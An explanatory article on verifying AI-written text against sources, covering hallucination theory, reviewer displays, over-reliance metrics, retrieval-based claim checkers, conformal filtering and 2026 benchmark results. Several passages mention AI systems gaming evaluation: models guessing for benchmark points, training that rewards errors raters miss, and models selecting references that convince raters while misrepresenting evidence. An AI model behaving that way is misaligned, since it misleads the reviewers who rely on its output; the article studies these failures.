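# Checking AI-written text against sources: showing evidence to a human reviewer compared with automated verdicts

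## The problem: checking what a language model has written

A language model is a program that generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. Their prose reads smoothly whether or not it is accurate. Researchers call a plausible falsehood a hallucination. A related fault is citing a source that does not support the statement.

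There are two ways to look for these errors. In the first, an automated system called a checker searches for sources, compares them with each claim in the text, and gives a verdict such as "accurate" or "inaccurate". A claim is a single statement that a reader could judge supported or unsupported on its own. In the second, the system runs the same search, but a human reviewer reads the passages it finds and decides. It isn't obvious which way catches more errors. A good checker may be more accurate than the reviewer, and a reviewer who sees its verdict may simply copy it.

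### Why the errors occur

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate the errors of this stage to a simpler task, deciding whether a given sentence is valid. Any model can do that task after a fashion: count a sentence as valid if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. If the resulting classifier makes mistakes, the model must also generate errors, at roughly twice the rate:

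$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and erroneous sentences. |V|/|E| is the number of valid sentences divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern lets a model infer the date. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them. The argument assumes training text without errors, but real text has many, and models reproduce some of them too.

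Researchers dispute whether all this makes hallucination inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The two positions are closer than they look, because such a program would leave most questions unanswered.

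Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points per error. At t = 0.9, an error loses nine points, so answering improves the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Human raters also discourage abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

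The common remedy is retrieval, which means looking things up in outside documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes it, a retriever finds relevant documents and a language model drafts its answer from them, often with citations in the text. The search can also come after the writing, as it does in a checker. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) calls this post-generation attribution. The model writes first, and the system then looks for sources for each claim.

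Retrieval helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that a model still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. *How Do LLMs Cite?* raises the possibility that a model answers from its training and then attaches a reference that merely looks right, so someone still has to compare the claim with the source.

### Source support and truth

In this invented example, a model writes: "The Velling Bridge opened in 1931 and closed to all traffic in 2019, after inspectors found cracks in its east tower." The system retrieves a local-history page that says: "The Velling Bridge opened in May 1931. In 2019 inspectors found cracks in the east tower and the council closed the bridge. The order covered motor vehicles only, and the footway stayed open."

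The sentence contains several claims. The passage supports the opening date and the cracks, and it contradicts the closure to all traffic. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test for support: whether a reader would affirm the claim with "According to" and the name of the source put in front of it. "According to the local-history page, the Velling Bridge opened in 1931" passes this test.

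A claim can pass the test and still be false. If the bridge opened in 1932 but whoever wrote the source page copied a misprinted date, a claim that repeats that date is supported but false. A true claim can also fail the test. If the model had correctly added that the bridge is green, the addition would have been unsupported because the passage doesn't mention the bridge's color. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factuality out of their test and treat the quality of the source as a separate question.

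What counts as an error depends on whether an answer must be faithful to a reference or factually correct. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define a rule for each in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is faulty if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is faulty only if the reference contradicts a claim or a specific claim is untrue. The green paint breaks the faithfulness rule but satisfies the factual-correctness rule. The faithfulness rule suits someone checking a summary, while the factual-correctness rule suits someone checking an encyclopedia article. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that people who use AI for knowledge-heavy work often care more about being able to verify a statement than about its merely being correct.

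DeepMind's GopherCite system answered questions and quoted its evidence. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that human raters marked this answer as supported, though it is literally false. A deeper problem, they argue, is that probably no web page says Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote something has nothing to quote for the true answer.

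Checkers still mostly test whether sources support a claim, rather than whether it is true, because truth can be hard to judge when a claim is technical, vague or subjective. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argue that people find support much easier to judge than truth, and that it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging it. Checkers also have to decide which sources to trust, and a wrong decision can invalidate the rest of the check.

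### What a reviewer can be given

For the Velling Bridge sentence, a reviewer might receive any of the following. In this example the checker has made a mistake.

| Display | What the reviewer sees besides the sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No help; the reviewer searches the web |
| Whole source | The full local-history page, with the relevant lines somewhere in it |
| Evidence | The three quoted lines, word for word, with a link |
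| Explanation | "The council closed the bridge in 2019 after inspectors found cracks in the east tower, as the sentence states." |
| Verdict | "Accurate" |
| Verdict with confidence | "Accurate (85%)" |

Evidence means verbatim passages without the checker's opinion of the claim, and an explanation is text that a model writes to justify a verdict or an answer. The flaw in the table's explanation is hard to notice because the events it describes did happen, but it omits the one line that matters. A reviewer with the evidence can read that line. Evidence can also mislead if it is poorly selected. If the system had quoted only the first two lines of the passage, the reviewer would have reached the wrong conclusion from a genuine quotation. Showing the whole page avoids that risk but takes the reviewer longer to read. Menick and colleagues chose short quotations over links to entire pages because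 raters can appraise them faster.

Confidence is the checker's estimate of the probability that its verdict is right. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 85% of the verdicts marked 85% are correct, and it can help decide which claims a person needs to check. Real systems usually show several kinds of output together. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind so that they could show or withhold its search results, evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence separately.

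### Three comparisons under one question

The question "Is it better to show people evidence or to automate the verdict?" can mean at least three things, and answering one does not answer the others.

Someone deciding whether to employ reviewers needs to compare a human who has the evidence with the automated checker alone. Someone designing a screen for reviewers who will be there anyway needs to compare a human who has the evidence with a human who has the verdict. Someone hoping to get better results by combining human and AI needs to compare the combination with each working alone. The combination might be a person reading AI output, or the two might divide the claims between them. If it is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone, this is called complementarity.

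Showing reviewers a verdict or evidence can make them more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the automated checker alone. In a hypothetical case, reviewers label 68% of claims correctly without help, 74% with a verdict and 76% with evidence, while the checker alone labels 80% correctly. Evidence helps reviewers more than the verdict does, but an organisation that cared only about accuracy would do best to use the checker alone, unless a combination of reviewers and checker exceeded 80%.

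Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define human augmentation as the combination beating the human alone, and human-AI synergy as it beating both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is the easier standard, and the relevant one where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In other settings, they argue, most people who praise human-AI teams have synergy in mind, since without it one would simply use the human or the AI, whichever was better. Many experiments cannot test for synergy, because they do not measure the AI working alone. Of the 1,955 effect sizes that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected from experiments with generative AI, only 171 came with such a measurement.

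### Measuring the reviewer

Overall accuracy is the share of claims that the reviewer labels correctly. It is an average over two very different situations. If the checker is right on a proportion p of the claims, and the reviewer's accuracy is a_R on those and a_W on the claims where the checker is wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W$$

If p = 0.8, the same invented reviewers might score 70% unaided where the checker is right and 60% where it is wrong, which gives 68% overall. With the verdict on screen, they might score 85% and 30%, which gives 74%. Their overall accuracy rises, but they catch half as many of the checker's mistakes. The better the checker, the less a_W, their accuracy where the checker is wrong, counts toward the total. A large drop in a_W can therefore go unnoticed, even though the checker's mistakes are the only cases where a second opinion is useful.

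Researchers call that loss over-reliance, but they measure it in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists the eight combinations of a reviewer's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision, each of which can be right or wrong. The traditional count treats every wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the reviewer was already wrong before seeing the advice and was not swayed by it. One way to avoid this is to collect a first judgment before showing the advice, then count how often reviewers switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Jain and colleagues instead use a separate unaided group, and define over-reliance as reviewers with the AI's help doing worse than reviewers without it on claims where the AI is wrong. This stricter definition is more useful for comparing displays because it isolates the harm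 that a display causes.

Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. Researchers can measure both over-reliance and under-reliance even when reviewers see only evidence, by sorting the claims according to whether the checker's hidden verdict was correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies don't measure reliance and only test whether the human and AI together do better than the human alone.

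Accuracy hides something else when most claims are true. Imagine 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and two displays tried on them:

| | False claims flagged (of 20) | True claims wrongly flagged (of 80) | Labelled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 16 | 16 | 80 |
| Display B | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| No checking, every claim passed | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Display A leads reviewers to four-fifths of the errors and display B to one-fifth, with identical overall accuracy. Doing nothing scores just as well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore treats checking as a problem in signal detection, with a hit rate H (the share of errors caught) and a false-alarm rate FA (the share of true statements wrongly changed). Sensitivity, the ability to tell one from the other, is

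$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Display A gives about 1.68 and display B about 0.80.

How readily a reviewer should flag a claim depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad and there are four true claims for every false one, a reviewer should flag a claim only when what they see is at least four times as likely to appear with a false claim as with a true one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in a medical leaflet, the threshold falls from four to 0.4.

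Time per claim should be reported alongside all of these measures. If reviewers need three minutes a claim with display A and one minute with display B, they catch 3.2 errors an hour with A and 2.4 with B, a much narrower gap than 16 against 4 per 100 claims. Whether the extra time is worth it depends on whether reviewers must check every claim or only as many as the budget allows.

### Ratings that train other models

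Developers often use reviewers' judgments to train language models as well as to check their output. They collect human ratings of model outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. GopherCite was trained this way, using ratings of whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Training can therefore reward errors that raters routinely miss. Jain and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying fact-checking displays. They argue that as models take on harder tasks, people find the output harder to judge, and unreliable ratings favour whatever looks good.

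Evidence can still mislead a reviewer. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives a model an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the balance of the evidence. They suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

Human labels are also used to evaluate models and checkers. If the labelers saw the checker's verdict while labeling, some of their agreement with it will be copying, and the checker will look more accurate than it is.

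## How a retrieval-based checker works, step by step

Most retrieval-based checkers work in four steps. They split the text into claims, search for passages about each claim, judge the claim against those passages, and combine the judgements. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant framework for checking long answers.

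The design took shape in 2023 with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measured how many of the facts in model-written biographies Wikipedia supported. A typical biography contained 26 to 41 facts, so paying people to check one cost about $4, and the team built an automatic version. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the method to other kinds of writing. Its checker skips opinions, advice and fiction, and it searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Comparing every fact in a biography with five documents takes 130 to 205 separate judgements. To reduce the cost, *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model that made such judgements about as accurately as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the price.

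Researchers still use all three. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) scores answers with Song and colleagues' procedure, run on GPT-5, and Magomere and colleagues use a larger MiniCheck model as their judge. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the 2023 checker, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of the Google-based one. The 2026 checkers mostly change one or two steps, for example by training the splitter or reading the sources twice.

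### Splitting the sentence into claims

Suppose the answer about the Velling Bridge continues: "It reopened in March 2021 after repairs costing £4 million, and no lorries have crossed it since." A language model might split this sentence, also invented, into three claims:

1. The Velling Bridge reopened in March 2021.
2. The repairs to the Velling Bridge before it reopened in March 2021 cost £4 million.
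3. No lorries have crossed the Velling Bridge since it reopened in March 2021.

Each claim has to make sense on its own, because the later steps don't use the rest of the answer. The splitter has therefore replaced "it" with the bridge's name and written out the date that "since" refers to. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has its splitter preserve negations, quantities, time markers and words such as "may". The third claim would mean the opposite if it lost the word "no", and if it lost the date, it would cover the bridge's whole history, so a 1985 photograph of a lorry on the bridge would refute it.

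A splitter can also hide errors. Yu and colleagues give their splitter only the answer, so the sources cannot influence how it words the claims. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, make the model copy claims verbatim, because a model that paraphrases may correct a mistake before the judge sees it. But strict copying would leave the "it" in the bridge sentence unexplained.

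How finely a checker splits text into claims also affects the score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier checker, produced four overlapping claims about a museum called Longwood House, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Such trivial claims are almost always true, so they inflate the score. Magomere and colleagues compared several splitters on the same test texts. The 2023 prompt from Min and colleagues produced about 23 claims per text and the 2024 prompt from Song and colleagues about 8, while a method trained to recognize when splitting would help the judge produced fewer than 2.

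Magomere and colleagues argue that the right size for a claim depends on what the judge can handle. They trained a splitter by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the judge's verdict on the original sentence was correct. They also rewarded claims that were checkable, kept the necessary qualifiers, named the people and things involved, and added nothing to the original. The trained splitter averaged about 8 claims per text.

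Some sentences lose their meaning when a model splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. In *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, Sun, Wang and Xu (2026) check claims without splitting them. They describe a claim about an unnamed actor in the film *East/West* that led a checker to the wrong person when it was split. On claims that link three or four facts, their method beat the splitting methods they tested, but two of those methods did better on claims that link only two facts. *MiniCheck* also judges whole sentences, after training on examples in which a document supports all but one of the facts in a sentence.

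### Finding passages

The simplest query is the claim itself. Song and colleagues send each claim to Google and keep the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. This can bias the search, because a query containing "£4 million" is more likely to return pages that repeat that figure, even if it is wrong. Sun and colleagues instead pick out the names in a claim and search for each one, which in the bridge example would be "Velling Bridge".

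A system can rank passages against a query by their words or by their meaning. BM25, a long-established formula, ranks by words. A passage's score rises with each query word it contains, and rises more for a rare word such as "Velling" than for a common one such as "bridge". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long passages from ranking higher merely because they contain more words. To rank by meaning, a system uses an embedding model, which turns any text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then scores each passage by cosine similarity, which measures how closely its list and the query's list point in the same direction.

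The two methods make different mistakes. BM25 would probably not match the claim about repair costs with a line such as "the final bill for the crossing", because they share almost no important words. An embedding model could match them, but it might also rank a report about repairs to some other bridge highly.

A checker may need more than one search. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) allow up to three rounds, and a language model writes each new query using what the previous rounds found. The first search might turn up the name of the repair contractor, and the second might find the contractor's accounts. In another paper, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), they let the model decide whether to search again, but caution that its decision to stop does not guarantee that the evidence is sufficient.

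What a verdict means depends on which sources the checker searches. Min and colleagues used only Wikipedia, and Yu and colleagues use only the documents that the answer was supposed to draw on. A fixed collection makes a check repeatable and settles in advance which sources count. For a question about what a subscription includes, the company's policy documents are the right authority, regardless of what a model learned from other sources. But a true claim fails the check if the collection doesn't mention it. The open web covers far more, but it changes from day to day and its pages can contradict each other. Missing evidence may be a bigger problem than conflicting evidence. When annotators working for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with Google results, they found both supporting and contradicting evidence for some part of the claim in only 7 cases. In 128 cases, the results neither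 supported nor contradicted some part of the claim.

### Judging each claim

Suppose the search finds two pages about the bridge. A council notice contains the lines "The Velling Bridge reopened on 8 March 2021. Vehicles over 7.5 tonnes remain banned." A long newspaper article begins "The council agreed a £4 million contract to repair the Velling Bridge." Much further down is the sentence "The work overran, and the final bill came to £6.2 million."

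The judge labels each claim supported, contradicted, or undecided. Under the rules of Song and colleagues, a claim is supported only if the passages support every part of it and contradict none. It is contradicted if the passages contradict any part, and undecided if they leave some part open or disagree about it. The notice supports the reopening date. The claim about lorries remains undecided because the ban makes it plausible but doesn't account for lighter lorries, drivers who ignored the ban, or changes after the notice.

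The verdict on the cost claim depends on how much of the article the judge is given at once. If it is given only the start, it may count the £4 million contract as support. The later line doesn't name the bridge, so a judge given only that line may ignore it.

| Claim | Passage by passage | After reading the full sources |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened in March 2021 | Supported | Supported |
| Repairs cost £4 million | Supported | Contradicted |
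| No lorries since | Undecided | Undecided |

Yu and colleagues use both kinds of reading. Their checker first compares the claim with overlapping windows of 25 sentences. If any window contradicts the claim, the first pass counts it as contradicted, even if other windows support it. If none contradicts it, support in one window is enough. In a second pass, the judge receives the full source with a pointer to the window that looked decisive, and must find its evidence again. This pass can overturn a hasty verdict like the one on cost, and it can combine evidence from distant parts of the source. On one of their two benchmarks, the second pass raised the share of faulty answers detected from 66% to 72% with almost no loss of precision. On the other, larger benchmark, extra false alarms cancelled out the gain.

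Oukelmoun and colleagues get some of the same benefit without a second pass. They cut the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, so that the judge sees it both whole and in close-up, with at most 31 pieces in all. Their judge is a small entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. They score the claim c as

$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{support}\mid k, c) \;-\; \max_k P(\text{contradiction}\mid k, c)$$

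where k runs over the pieces. The piece that best supports the claim and the piece that most contradicts it can be different. If the contract line gave the £4 million claim a support probability of 0.80 and the passage with the final bill gave a contradiction probability of 0.90, the score would be −0.10. A score near zero usually means that no piece has much bearing on the claim.

Other checkers use a general language model as the judge, which takes more computation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small entailment models matched or beat the language models they tested as scorers, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

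Many checkers merge "contradicted" and "undecided" into a single label, "unsupported". Song and colleagues did so because contradictions were rare, at 9 of the 320 claims. Merging the labels barely affects an overall score, but a reviewer can no longer tell which claims need correcting, like the £4 million figure, and which need another search, like the claim about lorries.

### Combining the labels

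The simplest summary is the share of supported claims. For an answer with n claims,

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where s_i is 1 if the sources support claim i and 0 otherwise. The bridge sentence scores one third. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind this score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. The second is the most doubtful for many texts. A wrong dose in a medical leaflet counts no more than a wrong publication date.

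An answer can also score 100% on the share of supported claims by making only one safe claim. Song and colleagues therefore combine this share with a measure of coverage, the number of supported claims divided by K and capped at 1. K is a typical number of claims for that kind of question. Their final score is the harmonic mean of the share and the coverage, so it is high only when both are high.

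A stricter rule passes a sentence only if every claim in it passes:

$$\text{pass} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

One claim here scores zero, so the product is zero and the bridge sentence fails. Magomere and colleagues apply this rule to sentences, and Yu and colleagues apply it to whole answers. Oukelmoun and colleagues use a softer version, the geometric mean of the claim scores, but still flag the whole answer if any score is zero or below.

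Under the strict rule, the judge's errors add up quickly. If it is right on 95% of claims and its errors are independent, it judges all five claims in a sentence correctly about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and all 30 claims in an answer about 21% of the time. Most of the resulting wrong verdicts are false alarms. A sentence with five supported claims fails about 23% of the time, because one wrong judgement is enough to fail it. A sentence with four supported claims and one unsupported claim still fails about 96% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because claims from the same sentence often depend on the same passage. If a misleading passage causes several wrong judgements at once, the errors are concentrated in fewer sentences, and the judge gets every claim right in more than 77% of five-claim sentences.

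Errors distort the share of claims that pass less than they distort individual verdicts, because a claim wrongly passed can offset one wrongly failed. The best automatic versions Min and colleagues tried came within two percentage points of the human score for each language model, but were less reliable on individual facts. A checker can therefore be good enough to compare language models and still be a poor guide for a reviewer checking a particular claim.

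### Confidence from repeated sampling

Some checkers have the judge model rate its own confidence. Sun and colleagues have the model return a verdict, its reasoning and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below 0.85 or 0.90, depending on the benchmark, the model re-examines its reasoning and may change the verdict.

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the judge several times and measure agreement. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs can differ. For example, if the judge labels the £4 million claim "contradicted" in nine runs out of ten, its confidence is 90%. Chen and colleagues test a variant in which the judge scores each claim five times and the system averages the scores.

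The other option is to repeat the writing. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, ask the original question again m times and test how strongly each new answer supports a claim s from the first one:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s)$$

Here y_j is the j-th new answer and η is a score from an entailment model. If five new answers about the bridge support the £4 million figure with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the claim scores 0.40. A model tends to repeat what it has learned well and vary what it makes up. Bouchard and colleagues compared this simple score with more elaborate ones, such as turning each claim into a question and sampling answers to it, and none did consistently better. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

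This method needs no sources, so it is easy to set up, but it cannot detect errors that the model makes every time. For example, a model that learned a misprinted date will repeat it in every sample. Repeating the judgement has a similar weakness, because ten readings of the same misleading passage may all give the same wrong verdict. Someone therefore has to compare agreement rates with labelled cases before treating 90% agreement as a 90% probability of being right.

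### Conformal filtering

A system that has a score for every claim still needs a threshold for keeping or deleting it. Conformal filtering sets the threshold from labelled examples, so that the filtered text comes with a stated error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method for language models. It has four steps:

1. Collect n answers to questions like those the system will face. Split them into claims, score every claim, and label each one as supported or unsupported. This is the calibration set, a name that has nothing to do with whether stated confidence matches accuracy.
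2. For each answer, note the highest score of any unsupported claim. Call this V. A threshold of V or higher would remove every unsupported claim from that answer.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the n values of V from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above τ.

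The resulting guarantee is

$$P(\text{every kept claim is supported}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

If the new answer comes from the same pool as the calibration answers, its V is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, ignoring ties. The chance that V is no higher than τ is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the threshold until few claims pass.

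Rehman and Yeh use 30 calibration answers. For a 90% target, k is 28, so the threshold is the third-highest V. For 95%, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set. A single unsupported claim with a high score can then determine how much the system deletes from every later answer. With so few examples, the system can meet a target above about 97% only by deleting everything.

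Suppose the three claims in the bridge sentence score 0.92, 0.71 and 0.55, and the threshold is 0.75. The filtered text reads "The Velling Bridge reopened in March 2021." This is correct, but the reader doesn't learn that the repairs cost £6.2 million, because the method can only delete claims.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims, which can make the results look much better than they are. In one test by Rehman and Yeh, with GPT-4o-mini and a 95% target, 96% of the filtered answers met the standard, but only 10% had any content, and 72% of those were fully supported. Across their six combinations of model and dataset, the filter kept 4% to 31% of claims at that target. In their later study, with GPT-6 Luna on the same type of question, 17% of answers still had content at the 95% target, and 89% of those were fully supported, compared with 65% before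 filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto had reported a milder trade-off with GPT-4, with most claims kept at targets of 80 to 90%.

Part of the loss probably comes from the scores. Rehman and Yeh multiply a passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and take the highest product. A false claim can therefore score highly because of a passage that resembles it but refutes it. For example, the line about the £6.2 million bill closely resembles the claim that the repairs cost £4 million.

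The guarantee's most important condition is that new answers resemble the calibration answers, which statisticians call exchangeability. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the data shifted and when they added misleading distractors. The stated error rate is also an average over answers, so a system with a 5% rate could make nearly all its errors on one topic, and the guarantee would not reveal it. A 95% target means that 95% of filtered answers should contain no unsupported claims, not that 95% of the claims in each answer are supported.

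The guarantee also depends on who labelled the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the labels can come from experts, crowd workers or even an automated fact-checker, and that the guarantee then holds for that labeller's idea of support. Chen and colleagues took labels from a language model, gpt-5-nano, and compared them with human ones. Rehman and Yeh had each model family label the claims in its own answers. A 95% guarantee based on a model's labels means that the model would approve 95% of the filtered answers. If the model regularly misses some kind of error, the filter will let that kind through without breaking its guarantee. Human labels avoid this circularity only if the people labelled the claims without seeing the checker's verdicts.

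Filtering can also remove claims that the remaining text depends on. Deleting the claim that the bridge reopened would leave the claim about lorries since then without its premise. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this for chains of reasoning by mapping which claims depend on which, and filtering so that what remains still follows. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes a correct dependency map, which may not exist in practice.

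### What a reviewer can see

Each step produces output that a designer could show a reviewer: the list of claims, the search queries, the passages, the label and confidence for each claim, and the text after filtering. The list of claims may help even without a verdict, because the reviewer can see that the bridge sentence needs three checks. It works best when each claim links back to the words it came from. Yu and colleagues split answers one sentence at a time to preserve this link, although reading the whole answer before splitting it gave similar accuracy.

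For contradicted and supported claims, their checker also returns the relevant passages. For undecided claims it returns none, so the reviewer can't tell whether the sources don't address the claim or the search was poor. Showing the queries and the pages searched would help. The method of Oukelmoun and colleagues selects the strongest passage on each side. For the £4 million claim, a reviewer could see the contract and the final bill together and work out that the contract gave the planned amount and the bill the actual one.

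Systems often return long passages. Of the studies that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and only 12% cite individual sentences.

A checker can produce intermediate text that a reviewer might mistake for evidence. Sun and colleagues have a model compress and paraphrase the retrieved passages into a short paragraph before judging the claim. This is convenient for the judge, but any mistake in the paragraph would mislead a reviewer too. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much summaries can differ from their sources. An automatic judge found 17% of claims unsupported when it compared answers with model-written summaries of the retrieved passages, and 88% when it compared the same answers with the original passages. The 88% figure may be too high, because the system had to trace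 each summary back to its source and often failed to find a match. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell where it differs from the original passages.

A checker that shows no verdict still influences the reviewer, who works from the claims extracted by the splitter and the evidence returned by the search.

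## Benchmark tests: how often automated verdicts are right

In tests from the second half of 2026, the best checkers correctly judged about four in five claims when given the right source. They often did much worse when they had to find the source themselves.

### Judging a claim against a supplied source

LLM-AggreFact, the public leaderboard for the judging step, uses 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each claim comes with a source text and a human label of supported or unsupported. The leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so a checker that passes every claim scores 50%.

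On 15 November 2026, the five leading systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5% for a system that combines two such models with a general-purpose frontier model. On a tenth of the claims, the combination scored 80.0% and the frontier model alone scored 79.6%. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the system, put its margin of error at about one point either way, so the ranking of the top systems means little.

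Averaged over the datasets, their system passes 82% of supported claims and catches 77% of unsupported ones. It does worse on summaries of full-length news articles, because these summaries tend to be correct except for one detail. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in them, and one of its component models caught 21 on its own. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, the full system and the leading systems all score about 60%.

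A system can score well and still raise many false alarms. In RAGTruth, the largest of the eleven datasets, 92% of the claims are supported. The system passes 85% of those and flags 91% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. At those rates it flags about 3,430 claims, of which about 1,150 are unsupported, so about two out of three flags are false alarms.

Paying for a stronger model doesn't clearly make automated verdicts more accurate. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, one of the leading decision models, with Astra, a frontier model, on 495 claims in October 2026. Jev scored 73.3%, while Astra scored 73.8% and cost 187 times as much. The two models disagreed on 75 claims, and Jev was right on 41 of them. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim checking, but they released every prediction.

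Tests of citations give a similar result. In July 2026, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compared eight models on whether a cited page supports the statement that cites it. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18% of the citations supporting their statements. Models were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "supported" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of supported statements it finds). Scores ran from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence intervals all overlapped.

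Some high scores come from the design of a test. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry in a September 2026 contest on checking scientific claims, where the test items came in pairs. Combinations of strong models got about 73% of the pairs right. Adding a rule that exploited the pairing, which real reports don't have, raised this to 93.5%, and also exploiting the numbering of the claims raised it to 94.9%.

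### Which stage goes wrong

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, separated errors of search from errors of judgement by testing the same models with evidence from an automatic search and with passages that human annotators had marked as relevant when they built the datasets. Two Llama models from 2024 were between 14 and 22 percentage points more accurate with the annotators' passages on each of four datasets. The search was especially poor on social-media claims about the climate, where the best method they tried found only 12% of the relevant scientific abstracts in its first five results.

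The August 2026 study also includes a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0 |
| The claim and passages from a search | 38.1 |
| The claim and the annotators' passages | 87.3 |

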